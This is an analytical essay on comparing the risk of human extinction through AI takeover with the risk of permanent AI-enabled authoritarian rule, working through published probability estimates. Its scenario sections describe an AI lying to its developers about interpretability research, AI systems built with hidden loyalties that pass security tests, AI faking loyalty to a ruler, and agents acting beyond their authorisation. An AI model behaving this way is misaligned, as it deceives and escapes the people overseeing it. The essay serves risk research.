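# How to compare the risk of human extinction from AI with the risk of permanent authoritarian rule

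## The two outcomes and the two ways of estimating them

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might one day cause human extinction. It might also let a small group set up a worldwide authoritarian regime that nobody could ever remove. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance worry about both risks but have mostly studied them separately, using different methods. They tend to estimate the risk of extinction by breaking the path to it into steps and multiplying the probabilities of those steps, while for authoritarian rule they tend to list the ways somebody could seize power and keep it. Anyone who has to divide money, research time or political attention between the two risks would like to know how they compare, but two percentages reached in such different ways are not enough to show this.

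Most of the percentages quoted in public are estimates of "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains the term as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. There is no scientific method for determining that probability, and people use "doom" to mean several different events. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The two figures are estimates of different things, because Amodei's phrase could include a permanent dictatorship as well as extinction.

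### A story for each outcome

Extinction means the death of all humans. AI 2027, a scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes in some detail how it could happen. OpenBrain, an invented American company, builds AI agents that take over its programming and then its research. As the systems improve, they become misaligned, meaning that they acquire long-term aims nobody at the company intended. OpenBrain's staff discover that the AI has been lying to them about interpretability research, the study of how such systems work internally, and suspect that it lies because the finished research could expose its aims. But a Chinese rival is only months behind, and the people who would have to order a slowdown would lose power if they did. In one of the scenario's two endings, they continue developing the AI. The government deploys it throughout the military and among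 policymakers, the country builds robots rapidly, and once there are enough robots the AI releases a biological weapon that kills everyone.

In this story, humans lose control some time before they die. By the time of the biological weapon, the AI has such a hold on the American government that a shutdown is very unlikely. This earlier loss of control is an AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control from nearly all humans, against the intentions of the people who built them. Extinction may or may not follow. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a misaligned system could gain most of its power peacefully, for instance by supplying valuable goods and services, and might avoid directly harming humans as it seeks power. The probability of takeover is therefore only an upper limit on the probability of extinction through takeover.

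The route to permanent authoritarian rule starts when a person or small group uses AI to take unchecked control of a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes how the head of an AI company could do this. He replaces his employees with AI systems that obey him alone and orders them to build the next generation with a hidden loyalty to him. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually the armed forces acquire robots from the same line, which pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Strikes and civil disobedience achieve little afterwards, because AI systems can do the strikers' work. They can also replace the ruler's accomplices, so he can discard them. If rapid progress in AI has given his country extreme dominance over all others, he can extend his control to the rest of the world, and he can set AI systems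 to pursue his aims far into the future.

Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project, develops a similar plot into a full story and draws heavily on Forethought's work. Kastner presents it as one of a few stories that seem to him about equally likely. The story assumes that the chief executive of a major AI company is hungry for power and takes it when the opportunity comes, and Kastner leaves readers to judge how plausible that is.

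The outcome that people compare with extinction is lock-in, which here means authoritarian rule over all or most of humanity that has almost no chance of ever ending. A coup in one country would lead to lock-in only if the regime spread and lasted. Older writing uses the term "stable totalitarianism" for a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries or forever. Lock-in differs from ordinary tyranny in its permanence rather than its cruelty. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* recounts that the Khmer Rouge held Cambodia for only four years and murdered about a quarter of its people. Cambodia still had a future after that regime, whereas humanity under lock-in would almost certainly never see the regime end.

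### Multiplying steps and combining routes

Both ways of estimating rely on conditional probability, the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. A valley may have a 1% chance of flooding this year, but a 90% chance if the dam above it breaks. The usual notation for the probability of B given A is P(B | A).

A chain estimate multiplies steps, each conditional on all the earlier ones:

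P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

In an invented example, there is a 50% chance that by 2050 developers build superhuman AI, meaning AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for gaining power. If they do, there is a 40% chance that they deploy misaligned versions of it widely, and if they deploy them, a 30% chance that those versions take control by the end of 2050. The chance that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%. The year 2050 is the horizon, the date by which the outcome must occur to count. A later horizon cannot lower the figure.

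The 30% is a conditional probability, so a forecaster has to imagine a world in which companies have already built superhuman AI and released misaligned versions of it, and then estimate what would happen there. Carlsmith warns that people may find it hard to adjust their beliefs far enough when they assume the earlier steps have happened. A forecaster who adjusts too little will usually set the later probabilities too low.

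A pathway estimate lists separate routes to one outcome. Any one of them suffices, so the outcome fails to occur only if every route fails. For three independent routes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

Suppose a head of state has a 10% chance of seizing power with AI, a company executive 5% and a group of generals 4%. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one would succeed is about 18%. Adding the three chances would give 19%, because it double-counts futures in which more than one would succeed.

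Independence is a strong assumption here, because all three routes might depend on the same circumstance, such as developers being willing to build AI that obeys one person. In the extreme case, the executive and the generals could succeed only in futures where the head of state could also succeed, and the combined probability would be 10%, the same as that of the likeliest route. If no two routes could ever succeed in the same future, the combined probability would be 19%, the sum of the three. The same three inputs can therefore give any answer between 10% and 19%, depending on how much the routes overlap.

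An extra step in a chain can never raise the product, whereas an extra route on a list can never lower the total. Neither method is wrong because of this, but multiplying the steps of one story leaves out other stories that end the same way, so Carlsmith treats his result as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. A list of routes doesn't show the steps within each route, because an entry such as "company executive, 5%" combines several steps into a single number.

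### Where the two kinds of estimate came from

The economist Bryan Caplan asked early on how likely permanent tyranny is. Previewing his argument on the blog site Econlib (2005), he noted that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and Chinese life became relatively normal after Mao's. Caplan asked whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or these were so by accident. (Two of the three regimes softened when the leader died, and AI systems that carry on a dead ruler's aims would remove that source of relief.) In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a volume on global catastrophic risks, he gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last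 at least a thousand years. He repeated the estimate on Econlib (2008) and acknowledged that it involved guesswork. He was worried about world government rather than AI, and feared that exaggerated alarm about other catastrophes would be used to justify it.

Caplan's 5% is therefore hard to compare with any recent estimate for AI. It covers a period of a thousand years, and it is for a regime that would have to last a very long time, but not forever.

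The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's concept of existential catastrophe covers both extinction and permanent tyranny. *The precipice* (Ord 2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that it cannot leave. An entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, explains that Ord further sorts dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. Lock-in under a dictator would normally belong to the middle group, which he calls enforced dystopias. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described such a future as "a world in chains" and explained that probabilities in this field have to be evidential, meaning judgements from the best available evidence and reasoning. Measuring a one per cent chance in the ordinary scientific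 way might take a thousand trials and ten or so occurrences, and nobody can run trials of the end of humanity's prospects. Estimates for both outcomes therefore rest on judgement, even when they are calculated by multiplying probabilities together.

Carlsmith's report, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known chain estimate for AI. He estimated from six premises that the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. His last premise is that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, so his figure, too, is not a probability of extinction.

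Forethought used the other method. It identified three features of advanced AI that make coups easier (loyalty to a single leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful systems) and traced how company heads, politicians and military officers could use them to seize power. Its summary calls the resulting risk "significant" but gives no percentage, so readers who want to estimate the probability of a seizure of power this way have to supply their own numbers.

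Little about the two outcomes requires estimating them in these different ways. *We made a map of the doom debate* describes a project at AI Safety Camp 2026, under Sean Herrington, that broke doom down into a tree of threat pathways and let users set their own probability for each. Lock-in can also be estimated as a chain, since somebody has to seize a state, then extend their rule over the world, then keep it.

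### The claim that tyranny is the likelier outcome

In February 2026 Edson Reistad posted "The Front-Running Catastrophe: Why P(Stable Totalitarianism) might beat P(Doom) to the Finish Line" on the EA Forum. He wrote it for *Draft Amnesty (2026)*, a week in which members may publish unfinished work, so it carries no special authority, but it states the problem directly. Later that year Reistad restated its main argument, which is that stable totalitarianism requires total surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted internal security, and that these need "strictly weaker AI" than extinction through misalignment does. If that is right, AI will be capable of supporting stable totalitarianism before it is capable of causing extinction through misalignment.

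Forethought's account is in tension with this. The coups it describes depend on AI that outperforms the best human experts, with capabilities far beyond those of 2025. If tyranny requires such systems, much of its head start disappears. The two formulas suggest a separate reason to think tyranny is more likely. Extinction requires every step in a chain to happen, whereas a seizure of power needs only one success among many attempts, so its probability rises with each attempt. Similarly, one throw of a die gives a six about 17% of the time, while six throws give at least one six about 67% of the time. But much depends on what counts as a success, because someone who seizes power in one country and holds it for thirty years still falls well short of lock-in.

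A decision-maker needs to know which risk is larger and where effort would reduce risk most. The larger risk can be the one that effort reduces less. If the risk of extinction were 10% and the risk of lock-in were 4%, a programme that removed one fiftieth of the extinction risk would lower it by 0.2 percentage points, while a programme that removed a tenth of the lock-in risk would lower it by 0.4 percentage points.

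The decision-maker also cannot assess the two risks separately, because they affect each other. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the United States merges its leading AI projects, brings in outside researchers and succeeds in aligning its superintelligence. Doing so gives a small committee of company leaders and officials power over humanity's fate, which they happen to use largely well. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless other risks make one necessary. It also raises the possibility that a coup leader could rely on secretly misaligned AI, rule for a while, and then lose power to it.

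The comparison therefore takes seven steps:

1. State both outcomes so that they cover the same people, the same horizon and the same starting assumptions about AI.
2. Build a chain estimate of AI takeover, and add the further step from takeover to extinction.
3. Build a pathway estimate of a seizure of power, with attention to what the routes have in common.
4. Estimate how likely a seizure in one state is to become global and then permanent.
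5. Check how much of the difference between the results comes from the form of the estimates, for instance by recasting each in the form of the other.
6. Place both outcomes in a common tree, a single branching diagram of futures whose branches sum to 100%. This brings out any competing risks, outcomes of which only the first to occur can occur, so that preventing one leaves more room for the other.
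7. Work out which measures lower each probability, by how much, and whether they raise the other.

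## Stating both outcomes so that their probabilities can be compared

Carlsmith's 5% estimate covers about half a century and Caplan's covers a millennium, so the matching figures do not mean that the two risks are equal. A forecaster has to define both events exactly before estimating their probabilities.

### What the published figures measure

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, and a rough calculation on the same page gives 0.3% over about the next century. The regime it describes would dominate all or a substantial part of the world and last for millennia or forever.

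In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, guesses "10% or something" for the probability of an AI-enabled coup and adds that he is thinking about the United States. The episode notes describe this as a 10% likelihood over the next 30 years, which a reader could easily take to mean anywhere in the world. Going only by existing political trends, without AI, Davidson would say around 2%. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he explains a coup as an illegal transfer of power within one country and gives Venezuela as an example of a gradual one. His 10% is therefore for a seizure of power in one state, and the regime would not have to spread or last.

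Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published "My views on 'doom'" in 2023 after people misinterpreted numbers he had given on a podcast. He gave separate probabilities for three events:

- An AI takeover has a probability of 22%.
- There is a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 percentage points of this, and other causes, such as a more destructive war, for the other 9.
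- There is a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within the same ten years. This is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other deaths and 15% for everything else, including a permanent dystopia.

By "most" Christiano meant more than half, so even his figures for deaths are not probabilities of extinction.

| Estimate | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | About 5%, later over 10% | AI permanently disempowers nearly all humans, an existential catastrophe | By 2070 |
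| Caplan on Econlib | 5% | World totalitarian government that lasts 1,000 years or more | Arises within 1,000 years |
| 80,000 Hours | Below 1% | Totalitarian rule over all or much of the world for millennia or forever | About a century |
| Davidson in The Cognitive Revolution | About 10% | Coup in the United States | 30 years |
| Christiano | 22% | AI takeover | No fixed date |
| Christiano | 11% | Most humans die because of a takeover | Within 10 years of powerful AI |
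| Christiano | 46% | Humanity's future is irreversibly ruined | Within 10 years of powerful AI |

People who quote an estimate often change the event it refers to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a Wikipedia list that gives Christiano's estimate of the risk of extinction from losing control of AI as 50%. The nearest number in his own post is 46%, but that is his probability of a ruined future, and it is about four times his probability that most humans die in a takeover. The same work quotes Amodei's range of 10% to 25% for a civilisation-scale catastrophe. That range covers both failures of the AI itself and harm done by people, organisations and nation states. A dictator seizing power with AI would presumably belong to the second group, so Amodei's range may include both extinction and permanent authoritarian rule.

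### Which events to compare

AI takeover would be easier to estimate than extinction, because it leaves out the uncertain step from losing control to dying. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a loss of control "likely results in human extinction". If that is right, takeover and extinction have nearly the same probability. Takeover is also more like authoritarian lock-in than extinction is, since almost everybody permanently loses power in both takeover and lock-in.

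Most people may survive an AI takeover about half the time, judging by Christiano's numbers, and he thinks survival depends mainly on whether AI systems care a small amount about humans. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also treats extinction and permanent disempowerment separately when it counts probabilities. The probability of takeover therefore can't be used as the probability of extinction. A forecaster should record both, so that anyone who doubts the step from takeover to extinction can replace it without redoing the rest.

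A forecaster estimating the risk of permanent authoritarian rule can count a regime in one country or only a regime that rules the world. For single countries, past coups provide at least some evidence about how often takeovers succeed. A national regime could also do lasting harm. Davidson imagines a future in which China remains a dictatorship indefinitely while the United States stays democratic, and calls this a permanent loss for the world. According to a profile by 80,000 Hours, entrenchment in one of the most powerful countries may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future, and one of its scenarios is the loss of a single large country. In a comment on the EA Forum, David Althaus quoted Stephen Clare, who wrote the profile, as giving a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that a totalitarian regime controls the world indefinitely. The profile's estimate for its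 broader outcome is much higher, at 0.3%. Althaus gave no number of his own, but thought the chance that such a regime would control "a non-trivial fraction of humanity's future" was considerably higher than 1 in 30,000.

The argument for counting only a global regime is that extinction would affect every country. A regime's reach also affects how long it lasts. Foreign enemies brought down several totalitarian regimes, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a global government's constitution could last for an extremely long time, with no competing states and with AI to help preserve it.

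"All or most of humanity" is a usable threshold if "most" means more than half. A lower threshold could include situations that humanity has already survived. According to 80,000 Hours, the Mongols ruled about 30% of the world's people, and about 33% lived under communist regimes in the mid-1980s.

The remaining choice is how long the rule must last, because a count of all seizures of power would include many that people later undo. V-Dem, a democracy research institute, found that 73% of the episodes of growing autocracy since the mid-1990s were followed by a return towards democracy, according to *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible*.

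Caplan's requirement of a thousand years is definite but much weaker than permanence. A regime with a 0.1% chance of falling each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but only about a 0.005% chance of lasting ten thousand. If the annual chance never drops below some fixed level above zero, however small, the regime will eventually fall. Permanent rule therefore requires an annual risk of collapse that keeps shrinking towards zero.

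Observers in 2070 could not know whether a regime would last forever, but they could ask whether it had disabled the three forces that 80,000 Hours holds responsible for the fall of earlier regimes: external competition, internal resistance and the problem of succession. A workable rule is to count the regime as locked in if a well-informed observer would then give it less than a 1% chance of ever ending. The 1% is arbitrary, but it makes "almost no chance" definite enough to estimate. An AI takeover has to meet the same standard, or we would be comparing a temporary loss of control with a permanent tyranny.

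### The horizon and the starting assumptions

Carlsmith chose 2070 as a reminder that he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to find out whether he was right. His argument doesn't depend on the date. Christiano counted most of his outcomes from the arrival of powerful AI, so that people who disagree about when it will arrive can still compare their views of what happens next. A calendar date is more useful for planning spending, and 2070 has the advantage that the best-known chain estimate already uses it.

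Using the same end date for both outcomes can still bias the comparison. Lock-in occurs when the regime becomes irreversible, but extinction occurs only when the last person dies. If AI took over in 2068 and the last humans died in 2075, a strict reading of the 2070 horizon would exclude the extinction, even though nobody could have prevented it after 2068. Forecasters can avoid this by dating both outcomes to the point of no return, so that an extinction counts if the takeover that causes it happens by 2070.

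The last choice is whether to make both probabilities conditional on developers building superhuman AI. Doing so keeps disputes about the pace of AI out of the comparison. If neither outcome can happen without superhuman AI, conditioning doesn't change which is more likely, because it divides both probabilities by the same number. But Reistad argues that tyranny needs only weaker AI, and if so, conditioning can change the ranking.

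Suppose there is a 50% chance of superhuman AI by 2070. If it arrives, extinction from AI has a probability of 10% and lock-in 8%. If it doesn't, extinction from AI has a probability of zero and lock-in 4%. Extinction is then more likely than lock-in conditional on superhuman AI, but lock-in is more likely unconditionally, at 6% (half of 8% plus half of 4%) compared with 5% for extinction. Decision-makers don't know whether superhuman AI will arrive, so the unconditional figures should decide the ranking. The conditional figures should appear alongside them to show how much the ranking depends on assuming that it will.

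Forecasters also have to make an assumption about how hard people will try to prevent each outcome. Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15% with realistic efforts to stop them, and at about 50% with no effort. 80,000 Hours says its figure is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist a would-be permanent dictator. That figure shouldn't be compared with Christiano's 50%, which assumes nobody tries to prevent a takeover.

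With these choices made, the two outcomes are:

- **Extinction:** by the end of 2070, misaligned AI permanently takes control from nearly all humans, and every human dies as a result, then or later.
- **Lock-in:** by the end of 2070, a person or group, or AI acting on their behalf, holds authoritarian rule over more than half of humanity, with less than a 1% chance that this rule will ever end.

Both probabilities are unconditional and allow for whatever efforts people will actually make. The first leaves out extinction from a war or an engineered disease that doesn't involve an AI takeover. Christiano's 9% estimate for other deaths suggests this omission is sizeable, and anyone who wants to include such deaths should estimate them separately.

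### Borderline cases

A dictator might arrange for AI to go on ruling after his death. 80,000 Hours describes how he could give an AI system control of the military and the surveillance apparatus and use error correction to keep its goals constant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. This counts as lock-in even though no human is in charge, because the AI is doing what the dictator intended. If the AI had only pretended to be loyal and pursued its own aims once he was dead, it would count as a takeover. The two might look identical to an ordinary citizen, but a forecaster has to separate them because better alignment would prevent an AI from faking loyalty and might make it easier to build one that is truly loyal to a dictator.

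An AI takeover that leaves humans alive needs its own category, separate from extinction and lock-in. It may well be authoritarian, in the sense that humans have to obey, but counting it as lock-in would add failures of alignment to the probability of human tyranny. A slower process that David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, described to Robert Wiblin in 2025 also needs its own category. In this process, AI systems faithfully follow their operators' goals, but humanity still loses control of its future through economic and political pressure. Duvenaud put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, but by doom he meant the destruction of much of what humanity values, so his figure can't be used as the probability of either extinction or lock-in.

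A tyranny that ends in extinction counts as lock-in only if humanity had already lost any prospect of escaping the regime. If an asteroid kills everyone five centuries after a regime is locked in, the outcome is still lock-in. But if the ruler's own AI is misaligned, overthrows him after ten years and kills everyone, the future counts as extinction through takeover, because his rule was never secure. Davidson finds a similar case very plausible, in which a misaligned AI encourages a person who already wants power to seize it, and carries out the plan in a way that lets the AI take over later.

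### Converting the published figures

Some of the differences between published estimates are only differences of period or condition, and arithmetic can remove them if the forecaster is willing to make an assumption. Caplan's 5% covers ten centuries. If the risk is the same in each, and r is the chance per century, then the chance of avoiding the outcome for all ten is:

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.95

This gives r = 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.5% a century.

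When both estimates are converted to probabilities per century, Caplan's 5% is less than twice as high as 80,000 Hours' 0.3%. 80,000 Hours sets the two figures side by side without converting them, which makes the gap look like a factor of about sixteen. *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), also from 80,000 Hours, has the same problem when it puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at "much less than 1%" and notes that others have gone as high as 5%.

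Carlsmith's figure can be made conditional. His first premise is that by 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build AI with the abilities his argument requires, and he gave this a probability of 65%. The catastrophe he describes cannot happen unless the premise is true, so:

P(catastrophe | feasible) = P(catastrophe) ÷ P(feasible) = 5.1% ÷ 65% ≈ 7.9%

The 5.1% is his product before rounding. The same division isn't reliable for his later figure of more than 10%, because his probability for the first premise may also have changed. If it stayed at 65%, the conditional figure would be above 15%, but if it rose to 80%, the conditional figure would be above 12.5%.

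80,000 Hours' estimate has a similar first step, a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible. Dividing the estimate by 25% gives a probability of about 1.25%, conditional on that step. This figure is not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 7.9% because the two conditions are different. AI might become feasible in Carlsmith's sense without making permanent rule possible, or even being built.

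Converting Caplan's figure assumes a constant rate, which is hard to believe for either risk. If nearly all the danger of world totalitarianism lies in the century when AI transforms government and war, his 5% for the millennium is close to 5% for that century. If the danger comes much later, this century's share is close to zero. Caplan also gave very different conditional estimates: 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the thousand years, and 25% if it falls to one.

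Assuming a constant rate would badly misrepresent Davidson's estimate. It would turn his 10% over 30 years into about 30% over a century, adding a risk in later decades that he does not believe in. He expects the world to pass through a limited period of danger, with the question probably decided within about four years. If AI systems throughout the economy, government and military then maintain the balance of power, he thinks a coup could become almost impossible without most people's consent.

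Davidson's figure covers only a coup in the United States. Estimating the risk of lasting authoritarian rule over the world also requires the probabilities that the regime would spread and that it would last, and converting the figure to a different period doesn't supply them. The arithmetic also doesn't make the original guesses more precise. Christiano said his numbers should be read as having half a significant figure and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another, so the decimal in 7.9% is only there to make the calculation easy to check.

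### Testing whether the ranking depends on the wording

A ranking is unreliable if it reverses when the forecaster narrows one of the definitions without changing any beliefs. Suppose a forecaster gives AI takeover a probability of 12%, extinction 5%, a seizure of power in a major country 15% and lock-in 1%. Comparing a seizure with a takeover makes tyranny look slightly more likely than the AI risk. Narrowing only the AI outcome, from takeover to extinction, makes tyranny look three times as likely. Narrowing only the authoritarian outcome, from seizure to lock-in, makes the AI risk look twelve times as likely.

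Christiano's estimates are a less artificial example. He gives takeover a probability of 22% and other ways of ruining the future 15%. The 15% includes permanent dystopia along with several other failures, so his probability of lock-in is at most 15%, which is lower than his probability of takeover. His estimates don't show whether extinction is also more likely than lock-in, because they only set upper limits on both, 11% for extinction through takeover within ten years of powerful AI and 15% for lock-in.

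80,000 Hours has set different priorities under different definitions. Its profile of stable totalitarianism rates that problem somewhat below its highest priorities, because the path to it involves several unlikely steps. *Extreme power concentration*, which covers a broader outcome, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world. The organisation may also have changed its mind about the facts, but readers would get very different ideas of how the risk of "AI tyranny" compares with extinction depending on which page was quoted as its view.

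## Estimating AI takeover and extinction step by step

The first step in estimating the risk of extinction through AI takeover is to estimate the risk of takeover. Carlsmith's report is the best starting point because he gives a reason for each number. He published the numbers in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, so readers can now check some of them against events.

### Six premises and their numbers

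Carlsmith's six premises are about what happens by 2070 with AI systems that have three properties. The systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from having power over humans. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the premises above it being true.

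| Premise | Content | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
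| Power-seeking | Some systems in use seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility comes from his forecast of AI progress, which draws on Open Philanthropy's research and on expert opinion. He doesn't argue for it in the report, and he encourages readers who disagree to use their own number. He gives incentives 80% because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very useful, for many jobs that people want AI to do. Both might also emerge as by-products of making AI more sophisticated. Most of the remaining 20% is for the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the same jobs without much planning or awareness.

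He found alignment difficulty much harder to judge, and settled on 40%. He thinks it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, because developers train AI until it scores well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the aims it acquires. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, and developers can restrict both its abilities and its circumstances. Researchers would also have fifty years to work on the problem, and training hard against any visible power-seeking might help a lot. Still, developers might release a dangerous system because it had deceived them, because it was too profitable to hold back, or because competitors were taking the same risk.

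The threshold for power-seeking, $1 trillion of damage, is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. His main reason for doubting that AI would ever do so much damage is that he expects "warning shots" first, smaller incidents in which weaker systems lie to people, break out of contained environments or gain access to resources without permission. The premise can only come true if people respond inadequately to these incidents. He still gives the premise a 65% probability, because some developers will be less responsible than others and will pressure the rest to keep up.

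AI could do a trillion dollars of damage and still be far from permanently disempowering nearly everyone. AI that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to large organisations that have AI of their own, and some of what it might use, such as a chip factory, costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. Frightening incidents can also lead to product recalls, new laws and treaties. Countries cut back nuclear power after accidents, and they have refrained from cloning humans. But Carlsmith thinks the world's position would look dire if it had already let AI do that much damage, and he puts the chance of disempowerment in that case at 40%.

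He leaves a 5% chance that an AI takeover would not be a catastrophe, because the AI systems might go on to create a good future. He doesn't expect intelligent systems to converge on good aims merely because those aims are right, though he admits he hasn't thought much about the premise that takeover would be catastrophic. That premise is a judgement about value. Leaving it out gives 5.4%, his probability of AI takeover by this route.

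### How far the result can move

When Carlsmith put low and high numbers into the chain, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. A range this wide doesn't require extreme probabilities for the individual premises. Six premises multiply to about 1% if each is 46% likely, about 5% (roughly his own estimate) if each is 61% likely, and about 40% if each is 86% likely.

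In a May 2022 note, he raised his estimate to more than 10% but gave no new numbers for the premises. Even if feasibility and incentives were both certain, his earlier numbers for the other four premises would multiply to only 9.9%. So unless he had come to give more weight to routes the premises don't cover, he must have become more pessimistic about alignment or about people's ability to contain a failure.

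In November 2025 Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He gave a double-digit probability that frontier AI would destroy or disempower humanity, which is consistent with his 2022 figure but doesn't narrow it. He also wrote that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the median person at Anthropic, and that he expected this to affect how much he emphasised misalignment relative to AI-powered authoritarianism, a threat he also cares about.

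Events have supported the feasibility and incentives premises more than the others. By autumn 2026, AI agents were carrying out long programming and research tasks with little supervision. Carlsmith's doubt about incentives was that planning might not turn out to be very useful, but companies now compete to sell systems that can plan and act by themselves. Raising each of these two premises to 95% and leaving the others unchanged increases the product from 5.1% to 8.9%.

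The other probabilities probably shouldn't stay where they were, because the 40% for alignment difficulty has to cover futures in which powerful AI arrives in the 2020s as well as the 2060s. One of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism was that researchers had fifty years to work on the problem, and an early arrival would remove most of that time. In *Pacing consensus*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki's admission is more credible because his company profits from scaling, but he was talking about the next stage of development, not what researchers could achieve by 2070.

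The evidence on power-seeking is harder to interpret. Developers have disclosed several cases of AI agents acting outside their authorisation, some against other organisations' computer systems. Carlsmith predicted warning shots like these, and his 65% already allowed for them, so their arrival alone shouldn't change the number much. How people respond matters more. Sloan sees a consensus forming in the industry that research needs to slow down, and Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

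Carlsmith gave three reasons for not relying on such responses. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. More capable systems are better at predicting which misbehaviour humans will detect, so the incidents may stop while the systems are still dangerous. And some developers may carry on anyway, much as countries kept burning fossil fuels for decades after scientists agreed on the danger.

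There is still almost no direct evidence about disempowerment, because AI has come nowhere near causing a trillion dollars of damage through power-seeking. No event so far provides evidence about whether a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe.

### A shorter chain with a lower result

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reached a lower figure in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superhuman AI. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who shares the book's pessimism, wrote a long reply, and he checked with the blogger what each step meant. The chain consists of five ways in which humanity could escape, each assuming that the ones before it have failed:

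1. Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power (10%).
2. Ordinary training makes nearly all such AI safe enough. The training in question is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer (70%).
3. Researchers invent better alignment methods, and developers use them (70%).
4. People catch AI behaving dangerously, shut it down and ban it until they have solved alignment (60%).
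5. AI turns out to be incapable of defeating humanity (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. The figure is roughly half of Carlsmith's, but the two forecasters disagree by more than that. Grouping their steps into three stages shows where:

| Stage | Carlsmith | Bentham's Bulldog |
|---|---|---|
| AI that could take over is feasible and attractive to build, or somebody builds it | 52% | 90% |
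| Alignment fails badly | 26% | 9% |
| Nobody stops the AI | 40% | 32% |
| AI takeover | 5.4% | 2.6% |

The grouping is approximate, partly because Carlsmith counts some of the response to warning shots under power-seeking, which falls in the second stage here. But assuming the AI arrives, Carlsmith's chance of takeover is about 10% and the blogger's is about 3%. The blogger's total would be even lower if he had used Carlsmith's shorter time horizon, since he told Harms that his estimate covered AI built at any time until the very distant future.

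Most of the disagreement is therefore about alignment. The blogger defends the first 70% by arguing that training pushes AI towards behaviour people like, and that existing models are friendly. Harms disputes this with examples of antisocial behaviour by chatbots, and thinks that the models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. In reply, the blogger conceded that early chatbots were better described as lacking agency, meaning that they didn't pursue goals of their own, than as nice. This weakens the case for the 70%, because the good behaviour of systems with little agency is poor evidence of how more agentic systems would behave.

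### From takeover to death

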